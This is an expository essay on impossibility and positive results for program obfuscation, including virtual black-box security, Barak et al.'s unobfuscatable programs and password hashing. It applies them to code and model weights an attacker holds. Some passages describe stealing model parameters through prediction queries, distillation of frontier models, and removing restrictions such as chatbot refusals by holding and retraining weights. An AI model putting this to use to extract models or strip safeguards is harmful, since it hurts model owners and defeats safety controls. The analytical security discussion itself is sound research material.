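# Impossibility results for program obfuscation and what they imply for code and model weights an attacker holds

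## What it means to hide something in a program the attacker holds

Program obfuscation is the rewriting of a computer program so that it gives the same outputs but its holder cannot make sense of it. Software companies use it to protect trade secrets and license checks in their products, and malware writers use it to slow down the analysts who study their code. Since about 2000, cryptographers have asked whether any such rewriting can be proven secure, and a 2001 theorem shows that no method is secure in the strongest sense for every program. The same question now arises for neural networks, whose behavior depends on a long list of numbers, the weights, which a developer may publish or a thief may copy. An *artifact* is a program or a set of weights handed over in full, so that its holder can read, run, copy and change it.

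### Queries and possession

A company can let customers use a program by running it on its own servers. The customer sends an input and receives only the output. Cryptographers call this *black-box access*, or oracle access. The company can log queries, limit their number, close an account or replace the program. If it sends the customer the file instead, it gives up all of that control.

Software protection researchers call someone who attacks software on their own machine a "man-at-the-end" attacker. Basile, De Sutter and colleagues (2023), in *Design, Implementation, and Automation of a Risk Management Approach*, contrast this attacker with an intruder who starts with only unprivileged access to a remote computer through a web interface. The two differ mostly in their tools. De Sutter, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research*, list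 emulators, debuggers, disassemblers and custom operating systems among the man-at-the-end attacker's tools, which together expose the software's internal state while it runs.

Suppose a program asks for a serial number and compares the answer with a number in its own code. An attacker who can reach the program only through a web form has to guess. If the attacker has the file, they can run it in a debugger, which can pause the program at any instruction and display its memory, and read the correct number at the comparison. They can also overwrite the one instruction that leads to the "wrong number" message. Someone who holds a model's weights can similarly inspect every intermediate value in the network and train it further on new examples, which someone who can only send it inputs cannot do.

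What counts as a successful attack depends on what the owner wanted to hide. It may be a secret value, such as a password or a decryption key. It may be a method. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2001), the source of the 2001 theorem, gives the example of somebody who has found a faster way to factor large integers and wants to sell a program that uses it without revealing the method. It may be a behavior that the artifact shows only in rare circumstances, such as a *backdoor* that responds to a secret trigger, and the owner hopes the holder never suspects it is there. Or it may be a *restriction*, a rule that withholds something the artifact could otherwise do, like the disabled "save" button in a trial version or the refusals of a chatbot.

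A holder who wants to remove a restriction usually knows about it already and can sometimes remove it without understanding much of the surrounding code, as with the overwritten instruction above, whereas someone who wants a key or a method has to learn something. Basile and colleagues count running several copies of a program in parallel among the attacks. Obfuscation doesn't address this common worry of software vendors, because an obfuscated program does whatever the original did, and a copy of it works just as well.

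De Sutter and colleagues write that man-at-the-end attackers with enough time and resources will always succeed against the practical techniques now in use, so commercial vendors try to make an attack cost more than it brings in. Cryptographers instead want breaking the protection to be infeasible, like reading a well-encrypted message without the key.

### The one-way compiler

That ambition goes back to the beginnings of public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the owner of the matching secret key can decrypt it. In *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976), Diffie and Hellman looked for an encryption procedure E that its owner could publish without giving away the decryption procedure D. Their first illustration was a matrix. The sender multiplies an n-bit message by an invertible n-by-n matrix of bits, and the receiver multiplies the result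 by the inverse matrix. Each step takes about n² operations. An attacker can compute the inverse from the published matrix in about n³ operations, which is at most n times the work of the legitimate users, and Diffie and Hellman called the example useless in practice.

Diffie and Hellman thought it more practical to exploit the difficulty of working out what somebody else's machine-language program does. Deliberately adding unneeded variables and statements would make this harder. They wrote that they needed "a one-way compiler". An ordinary compiler translates a program from a language that people read into instructions that a machine executes. A one-way compiler would produce instructions that nobody could feasibly translate back. They also required the procedure E to be "complicated enough to prevent its identification from input-output pairs", a condition that is important in the later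 theory. Scrambling the code doesn't help if an attacker can reconstruct the procedure just by trying it out.

James Ellis, of the British agency CESG, had imagined something similar in 1970. Boaz Barak recounts in *Technical Perspective* that Ellis suggested treating the encryption function as a look-up table with one output for each possible input. Such a table perfectly hides how the outputs were computed, because it contains only the outputs. But for 128-bit inputs it would have 2^128 rows, or about 3.4 × 10^38, which is far too many to store. The one-way compiler was meant to hide the computation equally well in a program of ordinary size.

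### The definition of an obfuscator

Neither proposal defined "incomprehensible" exactly. Barak and colleagues did, for *circuits*. A circuit is a program written as a fixed network of logic gates (AND, OR, NOT), with inputs of one fixed length and no loops. Circuits are easier to reason about than programs in an ordinary programming language. A neural network with fixed weights and a fixed input size is also a circuit, once its additions and multiplications are written out as operations on bits.

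An obfuscator O is a procedure, usually randomized, that turns a circuit C into another circuit O(C) and meets three requirements.

The new circuit, O(C), must give the same output as C on every input. Without this requirement, an empty program would qualify as an obfuscation of C.

There must be one fixed polynomial p, say p(n) = n³, such that obfuscating any circuit of size n produces a new circuit no larger than p(n). Barak and colleagues call this requirement *polynomial slowdown*. It excludes Ellis's table, which would otherwise count as an obfuscation if the party with black-box access also had time to query every input.

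The third requirement is security, since without it an obfuscator could return the circuit unchanged. Barak and colleagues gave it the name *virtual black box*, or VBB. For every efficient attacker A there must be an efficient simulator S and a negligible function α such that, for every circuit C of size n,

| Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S^C(1^n) = 1] | ≤ α(n).

On the left, A receives the full obfuscated code and outputs a single bit, its answer to a yes-or-no question about C, such as whether the third bit of the key inside is a 1. The simulator S never sees any code. The superscript in S^C means that S can send inputs to C and read the outputs. By convention, S is also given the circuit's size as 1^n, a string of n ones. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the input. A function is negligible if, for every polynomial p, it eventually stays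 below 1/p(n), as 2^−n does but 1/n^10 does not.

A simulator with only black-box access to the program can reach any yes-or-no answer almost as often as an attacker who holds the code, so holding the code gives almost no advantage. The simulator may depend on the attacker, but the same simulator has to work for every circuit, so it cannot have one particular circuit's secret built in.

Without the restriction to a single bit, the definition would fail at once. A could output O(C), a complete working program, and the simulator would have to produce a working program from queries alone, which is infeasible for some functions. The standard example is built from a *one-way function*, a function f that is easy to compute but for which, given almost any output y, nobody can feasibly find an x that produces it. From any one-way function cryptographers can build a *pseudorandom function*, which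 depends on a secret key and whose outputs look random to everybody without that key. No feasible number of queries to a pseudorandom function yields a program for it, because such a program would predict outputs that should look random. Barak and colleagues wanted to prove an impossibility, so they chose the weakest version of the definition, with one bit, and they remark that it is already too weak for many intended uses. The same paper also contains a weaker guarantee, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), which requires only that the obfuscations of two equal-sized programs with identical outputs be impossible to tell apart efficiently.

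Even a perfect VBB obfuscation would protect a program less than keeping it on a server, because a server can limit the number of queries. The VBB simulator can make as many queries as its running time allows. A bank can lock an account after three wrong guesses at a four-digit PIN, but someone who holds an obfuscated PIN check can try all ten thousand PINs in private. The definition doesn't count this as a breach, since black-box access also permits it.

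Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. None do if P equals NP, that is, if a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, described that question as still open on November 28, 2026, with most computer scientists expecting the answer to be no. Four days later, US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in current use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. Such discoveries count against particular systems. The assumption that some one-way function exists is far weaker than the assumption that any particular system is secure, so breaking several systems would not refute it.

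### Functions that queries give away

In the modern theory, Diffie and Hellman's condition about input-output pairs becomes the idea of a *learnable function*, one that somebody can reconstruct exactly from a feasible number of queries. Linear formulas are learnable. For example, an insurer's website might calculate a premium as 200 + 4a + 150c, where a is the car's age in years and c is the number of past claims, but keep the numbers 200, 4 and 150 secret. A visitor who enters a = 0 and c = 0 sees 200. Entering a = 1 and c = 0 gives 204, so each year adds 4. Entering a = 0 and c = 1 gives 350, so each claim adds 150. These three queries recover the whole formula, and a linear formula with d inputs takes d + 1 queries.

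The insurer could satisfy the VBB definition even by publishing the formula openly. For any attacker A who studies the formula, a simulator can make the three queries, write down the same formula, hand it to A and repeat A's answer, so the two probabilities in the definition are equal. Barak and colleagues point out that every exactly learnable class of functions is trivially obfuscatable in this way, even under the strongest definitions. The insurer must publish the formula that the queries yield, not its own source code, which might contain a programmer's comment or a leftover password that affects no output.

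An obfuscated program can meet the definition of virtual black-box (VBB) security and still protect nothing if its function is learnable. VBB security means that the code reveals no more than queries do, but queries to a learnable function reveal all of it. An insurer that wants to keep such a formula secret has to limit the queries, so it needs to keep the program on a server.

Some machine-learning models are nearly as exposed as the premium formula. Logistic regression, a standard way of predicting a yes-or-no outcome, computes a probability p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + β)) from the inputs x, using secret weights w and a secret constant β. Taking the logarithm of p/(1 − p) gives w·x + β, which is linear. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) explains that for a model with d inputs, d + 1 random queries are enough to solve for all the parameters with high probability. Tramèr and colleagues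 introduced this attack in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) and used it against commercial prediction services, most of which returned the model's confidence along with its answer. The attack depends on getting those confidence values with enough precision.

Neural networks are harder to recover. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) treats the network as an oracle and the attacker as someone who wants parameters that give the same output on every input. These need not be the original parameters, since different ones can produce identical outputs, for example when the neurons within a layer are reordered. The difficulty depends on the network's architecture and the conditions of the attack, so there is no general answer to whether networks are learnable. An approximate copy is much easier to get. In September 2026 the NSA (2026),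 together with the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, warned that China-based companies were distilling American frontier models on an industrial scale, which means training their own models on the outputs. A distilled model does not match the original on every input, so it does not show that the original is learnable in the exact sense. But the owners were still losing capabilities through queries, even though they had kept the weights on their own servers.

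A program's function can be learnable from queries even when the program contains a secret. For example, suppose a program holds a secret 64-bit number s and outputs 1 whenever its input is smaller than s. Each query can halve the range in which s lies, so 64 queries are enough to find it. A program that outputs 1 only when its input equals s cannot feasibly be learned this way, because each wrong guess eliminates only one of 2^64 candidates. Pseudorandom functions cannot feasibly be learned from queries either. With functions like these, the code might give its holder something that black-box access never would, and Barak and colleagues based their impossibility proof on one of them.

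## The 2001 program that reveals its secret in every form

Barak and colleagues proved their theorem by constructing a program that no obfuscator can protect. What the program does can't feasibly be learned from queries, but anyone who holds a working version, however scrambled, can extract its secret by running the code in the right way. The proof starts with two programs, joins them into one, and deals with a difficulty that arises only for circuits.

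### A program that tests other programs

Pick two random secret strings, α and β, each k bits long. The program C works like a password check that answers with another secret:

C(x) = β if x = α, and a string of k zeros for every other x.

The program D takes the code of some program P as its input, runs P on α and compares the result with β:

D(P) = 1 if P(α) = β, and 0 otherwise.

There is nothing unusual about a program that takes another program as input. Compilers do it, and so do virus scanners.

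An attacker who holds obfuscated versions of both, O(C) and O(D), can run O(D) with the code of O(C) as its input. An obfuscator must preserve outputs, so O(C) still gives β on α, and O(D) still outputs 1 for any program that does so. The attacker therefore gets a 1 without understanding either program. If C is replaced by Z, a program that outputs k zeros on every input, O(D) run on O(Z) outputs 0 unless β is all zeros, which has probability 2^−k, so one run is enough to tell C from Z.

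Someone with only black-box access is much worse off. Suppose the secrets are 128 bits long and the querier sends C 2^40 inputs, about a trillion. The chance that α is among them is 2^40/2^128 = 2^−88, or about 3 in 10^27, and C returns zeros on every other input, just as Z does. The querier can also send D any program they can write, but each program has a fixed output on α, which equals β with probability 2^−128. C itself would pass D's test, but the querier doesn't have its code and could write an equivalent program only by already knowing α and β.

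Virtual black-box (VBB) security requires a simulator, which can only make queries, to answer 1 about as often as the attacker does.

| Probability of answering 1 | Given C and D | Given Z and D |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker who holds the obfuscated code | 1 | 2^−128 |
| Simulator that makes 2^40 queries | some number q | within about 2^−88 of q |

To match the attacker, q would have to be close to 1 and close to 0 at once. A better obfuscator can't change the attacker's probabilities, because they depend only on the programs' outputs.

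Barak and colleagues trace all their impossibility proofs to this difference between a function and a program that computes it. Querying a function yields a list of answers, but the code is a short, complete description of the function that its holder can give to another program as input.

As defined, D never stops if P never stops, and no algorithm can tell in general whether a program will stop. We therefore change D to run P for a limited number of steps and output 0 if P hasn't finished by then. An obfuscator is allowed to slow C down only polynomially, so the designer of D can set the limit high enough for O(C) to finish.

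### Joining the two programs

The VBB definition covers a single obfuscated program, so Barak and colleagues join C and D into one program F, which takes an extra bit b. F runs C on the rest of the input if b = 0 and D if b = 1. The holder of O(F) makes two copies, fixes b = 0 in the first and b = 1 in the second, and runs the second on the code of the first. This completes the proof for programs that accept inputs of any length, without relying on any unproven assumption.

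The argument fails for the joined circuit F because a circuit accepts inputs of only one fixed length. Suppose D can take inputs of up to 10,000 bits. F then has more than 10,000 input wires, and writing it down takes more than 10,000 bits. The copy with b fixed at 0 behaves like C, but it is about as large as the whole obfuscated circuit, so it won't fit into D's input. Widening D's input makes the circuit larger too. Two separate circuits don't have this problem, because the designer knows in advance how large O(C) can get and makes D's input wide enough.

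The way out is to let the holder feed C to D one gate at a time, in encrypted form. Barak and colleagues give D a secret encryption key K and replace its single test with three operations, here called Bit, Gate and Check:

- Bit takes a number i and returns an encryption of the i-th bit of α.
- Gate takes two encrypted bits and a type of logic gate, such as AND. It decrypts the bits, applies the gate and returns an encryption of the result.
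- Check takes k encrypted bits and decrypts them. If they spell out β, it returns α.

With 128-bit secrets, the holder calls Bit 128 times to get α in encrypted form. The holder then works through the circuit O(C), calling Gate once for each gate. The result is an encryption of C(α), which equals β. The holder passes it to Check and receives α unencrypted. No single call depends on the size of O(C), so D can stay small however large O(C) is. If the holder has Z instead of C, the result is encrypted zeros, and Check reveals nothing.

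The attacker can run D without looking inside it, but they need the list of C's gates, which a querier doesn't have. A querier can call Bit, Gate and Check as often as time allows, but C accepts only unencrypted inputs, and the querier has α only in encrypted form.

For this to work, the encryption must survive somebody's constant use of Gate, which decrypts bits on request. The encryption of a bit b is a pair (r, f_K(r) ⊕ b). Here r is a random string, f_K is a pseudorandom function with key K, and ⊕ flips b if f_K(r) is 1 and leaves it alone if f_K(r) is 0. Without K, an encrypted 0 looks the same as an encrypted 1. Gate only ever returns new encryptions, and Barak and colleagues prove that one could replace all of its answers with encryptions of 0 without any efficient querier noticing. The same goes for the answers from Bit. After both replacements the querier would have no information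 about α at all, so before them the querier could have had no information that they could feasibly use. (A circuit can't toss coins, so another pseudorandom function supplies the strings r.)

If one-way functions exist, no obfuscator meets the VBB definition for all circuits. The theorem for circuits needs this condition because the encryption relies on a pseudorandom function.

For obfuscators that run in a feasible amount of time, Barak and colleagues prove impossibility without assuming that one-way functions exist. Suppose such an obfuscator, using random choices r, is applied to a program that outputs a bit b on one secret input α and 0 on every other input. The obfuscated program is easy to compute from α, b and r. Working out b from the obfuscated program must be infeasible, because queries would almost never hit α and the code is supposed to reveal no more than queries do. The obfuscator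 would then be a one-way function, but if one-way functions exist, such obfuscators cannot. The theorem therefore holds for efficient obfuscators even if P equals NP.

### Rebuilding the source

Telling C from Z reveals only one bit, which a vendor might not care about. Barak and colleagues strengthened the construction by adding a part that outputs the complete code of D and a random string γ on input α, and zeros on any other input. The holder finds α by the encrypted evaluation, runs C on α to get β, and runs the new part on α to get D and γ. These are everything the programmer put into the program, so the holder can write down the original source bit for bit. This takes roughly the square of the obfuscated version's running time. A querier can't distinguish γ from another random string of the same length, even when shown γ.

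The method works on every program that has the same outputs as the original. An obfuscator with unlimited computing time could search all equivalent programs up to some size and choose the most confusing one, but the source could still be recovered from it. The obfuscator fails even if it only has to hide the first bit of γ from a single attacker whose method its designer knows beforehand, or even if it only has to work for a small but non-negligible fraction of the programs in the family.

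Even if the VBB definition is too strict, the construction rules out the weaker goal of preventing anyone from rebuilding the source of a program whose function is hard to learn.

*Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation* contrasts a credit card number that a program outputs on input 0, which no obfuscator can hide, with one that appears only in a comment, which an obfuscator should hide. The secret γ falls between these cases. The program outputs it, so an obfuscator can't strip it out like a comment, but only on a single input that no one will find by querying the program.

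### Extensions

An obfuscator might escape the theorem if, on any given input, the obfuscated program may give a wrong output with some small probability ε over the obfuscator's random choices. The attack above can then fail, because the obfuscator could pick one of the enormous number of circuits that compute C, work out which encrypted bits the attacker will send to Gate while evaluating that circuit, and corrupt the answer to one of those calls. Any particular input would still rarely give a wrong output, because a different choice of circuit would have put the error at a different input.

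Barak and colleagues repaired the attack by letting the caller of Gate add randomness, so that the obfuscator cannot predict which encryptions the attacker will send. A call then depends on the chosen circuit only through the two encrypted bits and the type of gate. There are 2 × 2 × 16 = 64 such combinations, so a call goes wrong with probability at most 64ε. For a circuit of a million gates, the whole evaluation fails with probability at most about 64 million × ε, which is tiny if ε is negligible. Barak and colleagues left open the case of an obfuscator that only has to be right on most inputs from a given distribution, such as uniformly random ones. This requirement is much weaker, since the obfuscator could be wrong every time on a few particular inputs.

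Restricting the obfuscator to computationally weak programs doesn't avoid the impossibility result either. The class TC0 consists of circuits made of threshold gates, with a fixed number of layers however long the input. A threshold gate outputs 1 when enough of its inputs are 1, much like a simple artificial neuron. Barak and colleagues show that TC0 contains unobfuscatable circuits if certain products of two large primes are hard to factor. Their proof uses a pseudorandom function by Naor and Reingold that TC0 circuits can compute. So having few layers doesn't by itself make a circuit obfuscatable. But the proof concerns circuits designed to be unobfuscatable, and doesn't show whether networks produced by ordinary training can be obfuscated.

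Diffie and Hellman had in mind using a one-way compiler to publish a scrambled encryption program that contains a secret key. Barak and colleagues next turned to this use, and constructed encryption schemes, signature schemes and pseudorandom functions that meet the standard definitions of security but reveal their key to anyone who gets a program that computes them.

The signature scheme is the easiest to follow. Start with any secure scheme that signs a message m as S(m), using a secret signing key SK. Let U be the unobfuscatable program from the previous construction, with its hidden string γ. The new scheme signs m with three items:

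S′(m) = ( S(m), U(m), SK ⊕ γ ).

The last item is the signing key SK, disguised by flipping each bit where γ has a 1. People who see only signatures learn nothing useful from it, because γ looks random to them. They can also collect outputs of U, but that is only black-box access to U, which doesn't reveal γ. Anyone who holds a program for S′ also holds a program for U, so they can rebuild U's source, read off γ and recover SK.

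Such a scheme is contrived, but it meets the usual definition of a secure signature scheme, so meeting that definition doesn't make a scheme safe to obfuscate. The encryption version shows that no general obfuscation method can turn every secret-key encryption scheme into a public-key one. Particular schemes can still stay secure when their encryption program is published, and Barak and colleagues note that every public-key encryption scheme is an example.

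The same construction undermines an argument for expecting obfuscation to be possible. Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide any nontrivial property of what a program computes by examining its code. This suggests that a program's code is useful only for running it. Barak and colleagues formulated a version for circuits, in which any property of a circuit's function that an efficient algorithm can decide from the code can also be decided by an efficient algorithm that only queries the circuit. They showed that, if one-way functions exist, this version fails when the algorithm has to be right only on circuits from a specified collection. The unobfuscatable circuits are such a collection, because an efficient algorithm can decide the first bit of γ from their code but not from queries. They could not settle whether the version holds when the algorithm has to be right on all circuits.

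### Attackers who know something else

All of these examples are programs built to be unobfuscatable. In *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input*, Goldwasser and Kalai (2005) asked whether ordinary cryptographic programs can be obfuscated when the attacker has additional information, called *auxiliary input*. The simulator receives this input too.

Goldwasser and Kalai argue that real attackers nearly always have some auxiliary input. In one example, Alice wants her assistant Bob to read her encrypted messages about travel and no others. She gives him an obfuscated program that contains her decryption key and displays a decrypted message only if the subject line says "travel". A month later she gives him a similar program for messages about recruiting. Bob now holds two programs containing the same key, and a guarantee about each program alone doesn't cover what he might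 learn from the pair. Goldwasser and Kalai call the recruiting program a *dependent* auxiliary input because it depends on the secret in the travel program. If Bob's other program had come from Carol, who has her own key, it would be an *independent* one. In the formal definition, independent auxiliary input is fixed before the program to be obfuscated is picked at random from its family.

Their unconditional result is about *filter functions*, which return C(x) only to a caller who also supplies the solution to a puzzle contained in x. They compare this to an authority that certifies a user's public identity, a pair of numbers (N, y), only if the user can produce a square root of y modulo N. If the puzzles are NP-complete (at least as hard as every other problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly) and C is a pseudorandom function, no obfuscator gives the filter function VBB security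 against attackers with independent auxiliary input. The same is true if C is a secure encryption or signature program that takes its random choices from a pseudorandom function.

Without the filter, Goldwasser and Kalai could prove only that, with dependent auxiliary input, obfuscation fails either for every family of pseudorandom functions or for some very simple programs. These programs release one secret bit to anyone who solves a given puzzle.

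Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues (2014), in *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator*, removed the either-or by assuming that indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exists. Under that assumption, no family of pseudorandom functions has a VBB obfuscator that is secure with auxiliary input, even independent auxiliary input. The result is odd because assuming that one kind of obfuscation exists rules out another kind.

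The argument compares the length of a program with the length of its outputs. Suppose O(f), the obfuscated version of a pseudorandom function f, is a million bits long, and the outputs of f on some list of inputs total two million bits. There are about 2^1,000,000 programs of a million bits and 2^2,000,000 strings of two million bits, so hardly any string of that length can be produced by a million-bit program. Because the outputs of f look random without the key, someone with only black-box access can collect all the outputs on the list but can't feasibly find a million-bit program that generates them, while anyone who holds O(f) already has one.

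Bitansky and colleagues turn this difference into a leaked secret with *witness encryption*, which locks a message under a puzzle. Anyone with a solution can read the message, but if no solution exists, nobody can feasibly read it. Here the message is a random bit, and the puzzle is to find a program of at most a million bits that gives the outputs on the list. The attacker receives the locked bit as auxiliary input and unlocks it with O(f), which is a solution. A querier can't distinguish the outputs of f from truly random ones. If the outputs were truly random, the puzzle would almost certainly have no solution and the bit would stay hidden, so the querier can't read it in the real case either.

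The locked bit depends on f. For auxiliary input that is independent of f, Bitansky and colleagues give the attacker an obfuscated program that takes any sufficiently small program as input, runs it on the listed inputs and applies a pseudorandom function with its own secret key to the results. An attacker who holds O(f) can feed it to this program and get an answer, but an attacker who can only query f has nothing small enough to feed in. This works much as the 2001 construction does, except that the attacker now receives the counterpart of D separately and the protected program is an ordinary pseudorandom function.

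Although the functions have become natural, the auxiliary input is still an artificial program that no vendor has a reason to publish. Alice's two programs for Bob are realistic, but nobody has shown that these two in particular would leak her key.

Bitansky and colleagues have a good reply. The VBB definition requires that a simulator exist for each attacker but gives no method of finding one, so somebody could break an obfuscated program in practice without anyone learning how to break the mathematical assumption behind it. A more useful guarantee would provide one *universal* simulator, which takes the code of any attacker and does as well with queries as that attacker does with the program. They prove that this guarantee is equivalent to security with auxiliary input, because an attacker can treat a string of auxiliary input as a program and run it, so a simulator that works for every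 such string works for every attacker. Under the same assumption as before, therefore, no family of pseudorandom functions has a VBB obfuscator with a universal simulator. This statement involves no strange extra information.

Their results do not rule out an obfuscator for natural pseudorandom functions that meets the original 2001 definition, which allows a different simulator for each attacker and gives the attacker no auxiliary input. In 2014 they wrote that researchers did not yet understand well which programs have VBB obfuscators.

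### The objection that the example is contrived

Barak and colleagues called their counterexample "somewhat contrived" in 2001 and kept the phrase in the 2012 journal version. Commercial software doesn't usually contain a component that checks whether its input is a disguised copy of the rest of the program, and a vendor who wants to hide a license check can leave such a component out. The counterexample therefore leaves open why the vendor should care about the theorem.

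Barak and colleagues think it is hopeless to avoid the counterexample by obfuscating only programs below some level of computing power, because the counterexample needs hardly more power than a pseudorandom function. A class too weak to contain it would also be too weak for much of cryptography, including many of the programs that people most want to protect. In the journal version, they add that other restrictions might work better, such as limits on what the programs are for. In 2001 they called the virtual black-box approach to obfuscators "inherently flawed", but by 2012 they wrote this only of *general-purpose* obfuscators.

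The narrower verdict seems right. A general-purpose obfuscator is appealing because its user doesn't have to analyze the input program, and the theorem removes this convenience. Some secure signature schemes reveal their key in every obfuscated form, so a developer who wants to hand out a signing program needs an argument about that particular scheme. There is reason to hope that a scheme that isn't contrived can be obfuscated safely, but this isn't a proof. Barak and colleagues also stressed that programs might be unintelligible in some weaker but still precise sense, such as iO, which their proof doesn't exclude.

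The theorem shows that every obfuscator fails on some programs, not that a determined attacker can reverse-engineer any program. The proof contains no attack on other programs. The holder of the 2001 program can rebuild its source without understanding the scrambled code, by copying its gates one after another into a calculation that D was designed to carry out. Without D, only C is left, which outputs β on one secret input, α, and zeros on all others. The proof gives no way to find α from an obfuscated C.

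## A password check that can be hidden

A password check like C, but with a one-bit answer, is a *point function*, which outputs 1 on one secret input α and 0 on all others. Cryptographers have known how to hide α in the code since 1997, four years before Barak and colleagues defined virtual black-box (VBB) security.

### Storing a hash instead of the password

Anyone with a debugger can read a password stored in a program. Operating systems have long avoided this by storing a *hash* of the password, which is the output of a public function that scrambles any input into a string of fixed length. To check an entry, the computer hashes it and compares the result with the stored hash.

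*Positive Results and Techniques for Obfuscation* (Lynn, Prabhakaran and Sahai, 2004) proved that this common practice meets the VBB standard if the hash function R behaves like a *random oracle*. This is an idealized function that anyone can evaluate and that gives an independent random output for each new input. The obfuscated check stores r = R(α) and accepts x if R(x) = r. For k-bit passwords, R outputs 2k bits. The chance that any of the other 2^k − 1 passwords also hashes to r is then less than 2^k/2^(2k) = 2^(−k), so the obfuscated check almost certainly agrees with the original on every input.

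The proof needs a simulator that can query the password check but doesn't know α. The simulator picks a random 2k-bit string r and gives it to the attacker as the stored hash. Whenever the attacker asks for the hash of a string q, the simulator tries q on the password check. If the check accepts q, the simulator returns r. Otherwise it returns a new random string. The attacker can't distinguish this from the real program, because the strings have exactly the same distribution. The simulator makes one query for each hash the attacker computes, so the stored hash is useful only for testing guesses.

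Real hash functions are fixed public algorithms, not random oracles. *Practical Implementations of Program Obfuscators for Point Functions*, by Di Crescenzo, Bahler and colleagues, cites an earlier proof that some schemes are secure with a random oracle but almost certainly insecure with any real function. The result of Lynn and colleagues is therefore good evidence for the design, but it doesn't guarantee that the design is secure with any particular hash function.

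### Doing without the random oracle

*On Obfuscating Point Functions* (Wee, 2005) identifies Ran Canetti's 1997 construction as the first. Canetti's program uses exponentiation modulo a prime p. For a password α, it stores a random number u and v = u^α mod p, and it accepts an input x if u^x mod p equals v. For example, with p = 23, u = 2 and α = 7, it stores (2, 13), because 2^7 = 128 leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23. It rejects the input 5, which gives 9. In practice p is about 2,048 bits long, which is meant to make it infeasible to compute α from v.

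That isn't enough for VBB security, which also requires that the code not reveal even one bit of information about α. Canetti's proof therefore relies on the *decisional Diffie-Hellman* assumption. Under this assumption, someone who sees g^a and g^b, for random exponents a and b, can't tell g^ab from a random power of g. Passwords aren't uniformly random, so Canetti also had to assume that the problem stays hard even if one exponent comes from a non-uniform distribution, as long as each value has negligible probability.

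Wee started from a *one-way permutation* π, a one-way function that maps the n-bit strings one-to-one onto themselves. Storing π(α) would not be safe, because a one-way permutation can still reveal part of its input. For example, π could copy the first bit of the password and apply another one-way permutation to the rest. Wee's program stores parities instead. The obfuscator picks a random set of positions and records whether the password has an even or odd number of 1s there. It then applies π to the password, records the parity of the result at a new random set of positions, and repeats this on each new result until it has 3n parities. A given wrong password matches all of them with probability 2^−3n.

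Goldreich and Levin proved that anyone who can predict such parities noticeably better than by chance can reconstruct the whole string, and so invert π. But an ordinary one-way permutation may still be easy to invert on a vast number of inputs, as long as they make up a negligible fraction of all 2^n, and the password might be one of them. Wee assumes that a program of size s can invert π on at most s^c inputs, for some constant c. A given attacker then learns too much about so few passwords that the simulator can carry a list of them. The simulator tries each one on the password check. If one works, the simulator can build the obfuscated program itself. If none works, it gives the attacker random bits instead, and the attacker behaves almost the same way as it would with the obfuscated program.

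This assumption is far stronger than the usual ones in cryptography, and Wee doesn't argue that it is reasonable, but something like it is unavoidable. The obfuscated check is a circuit, so an attacker can ask whether any input that starts with a 1 makes it output 1. Wee shows that if an algorithm could answer such questions much faster than by trying every input, nobody could obfuscate point functions.

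Like the 2001 definition, Wee's guarantee covers only attackers who output a single bit. Lynn and colleagues avoid this limit because their simulator can choose the random oracle's answers.

Point-function obfuscation is efficient enough to use. Di Crescenzo and colleagues measured 0.0002 seconds per check for the hash version with 2,048-bit inputs and 0.0139 seconds for a version of Canetti's construction. A version meant to resist quantum computers took less than 2.6 seconds but needed up to 3.1 gigabytes of storage.

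### How long guessing takes

According to Wee, the VBB guarantee for passwords means that an attacker can't do much better than a dictionary attack, which tries likely passwords one after another. How much protection this gives depends on the password. Suppose the attacker can test a billion guesses a second.

| Secret | Possibilities | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| Four-digit PIN | 10,000 | 0.00001 seconds |
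| Eight random lowercase letters | 26^8 ≈ 2.09 × 10^11 | 209 seconds |
| Random 50-bit key | 2^50 ≈ 1.13 × 10^15 | 13 days |
| Random 128-bit key | 2^128 ≈ 3.4 × 10^38 | about 10^22 years |

On average, the attacker succeeds halfway through the search. *Benchmarking Obfuscators of Functionality* (Thomborson, 2015) treats keys shorter than 50 bits as generally vulnerable to such searches.

A designer can slow the attacker down by applying the hash function 10,000 times for each guess. The attacker can then make only 100,000 guesses a second, so trying every eight-letter password takes about 24 days. Trying every PIN still takes only a tenth of a second. More repetitions would slow the attacker further, but the legitimate user has to wait for them too.

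Lynn and colleagues point out that splitting a secret into parts can also make it much easier to guess. Suppose a document is behind five passwords in a row, and the attacker has narrowed each one down to 10,000 possibilities. Trying all 10^20 combinations would take more than 3,000 years. But if the program confirms each password separately, the attacker needs at most 50,000 guesses. They therefore constructed a check that gives no response until the whole combination is right.

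### Using the password as a key

Hiding the password doesn't protect a program that merely checks it and then carries on. As Thomborson notes, an attacker can bypass the check like an ordinary serial-number check, for example by replacing it with a stub that always returns "true".

The remedy is to encrypt whatever the password unlocks, using the password as the key. In the construction of Lynn and colleagues, the obfuscator picks a random string ψ, called a *salt*, hashes it together with the password α, and splits the result into two parts, a and b. The program stores ψ, a and c = β ⊕ b, where β is the hidden message and ⊕ flips each bit of β where b has a 1. When a user enters x, the program hashes ψ with x and compares the first part of the result with a. If they match, it uses the second part to reverse the flips and outputs β. An attacker who removes the comparison but enters a wrong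 password gets only random noise, because the program combines c with the wrong string.

The message β can be a document, a key or a piece of executable code. Without the password, the holder of the program knows that the program contains a hidden message and how long it is, but can't read or run it. Anyone who enters the right password gets all of β and can pass it on.

The salt hides whether two programs check for the same password. Without it, both would contain the same hash, so anyone holding them could see that the passwords match. Queries wouldn't reveal this to someone who can't guess the password. With different salts the stored strings are unrelated, and Lynn and colleagues prove that any feasible number of these salted programs stay secure even when an attacker holds them all.

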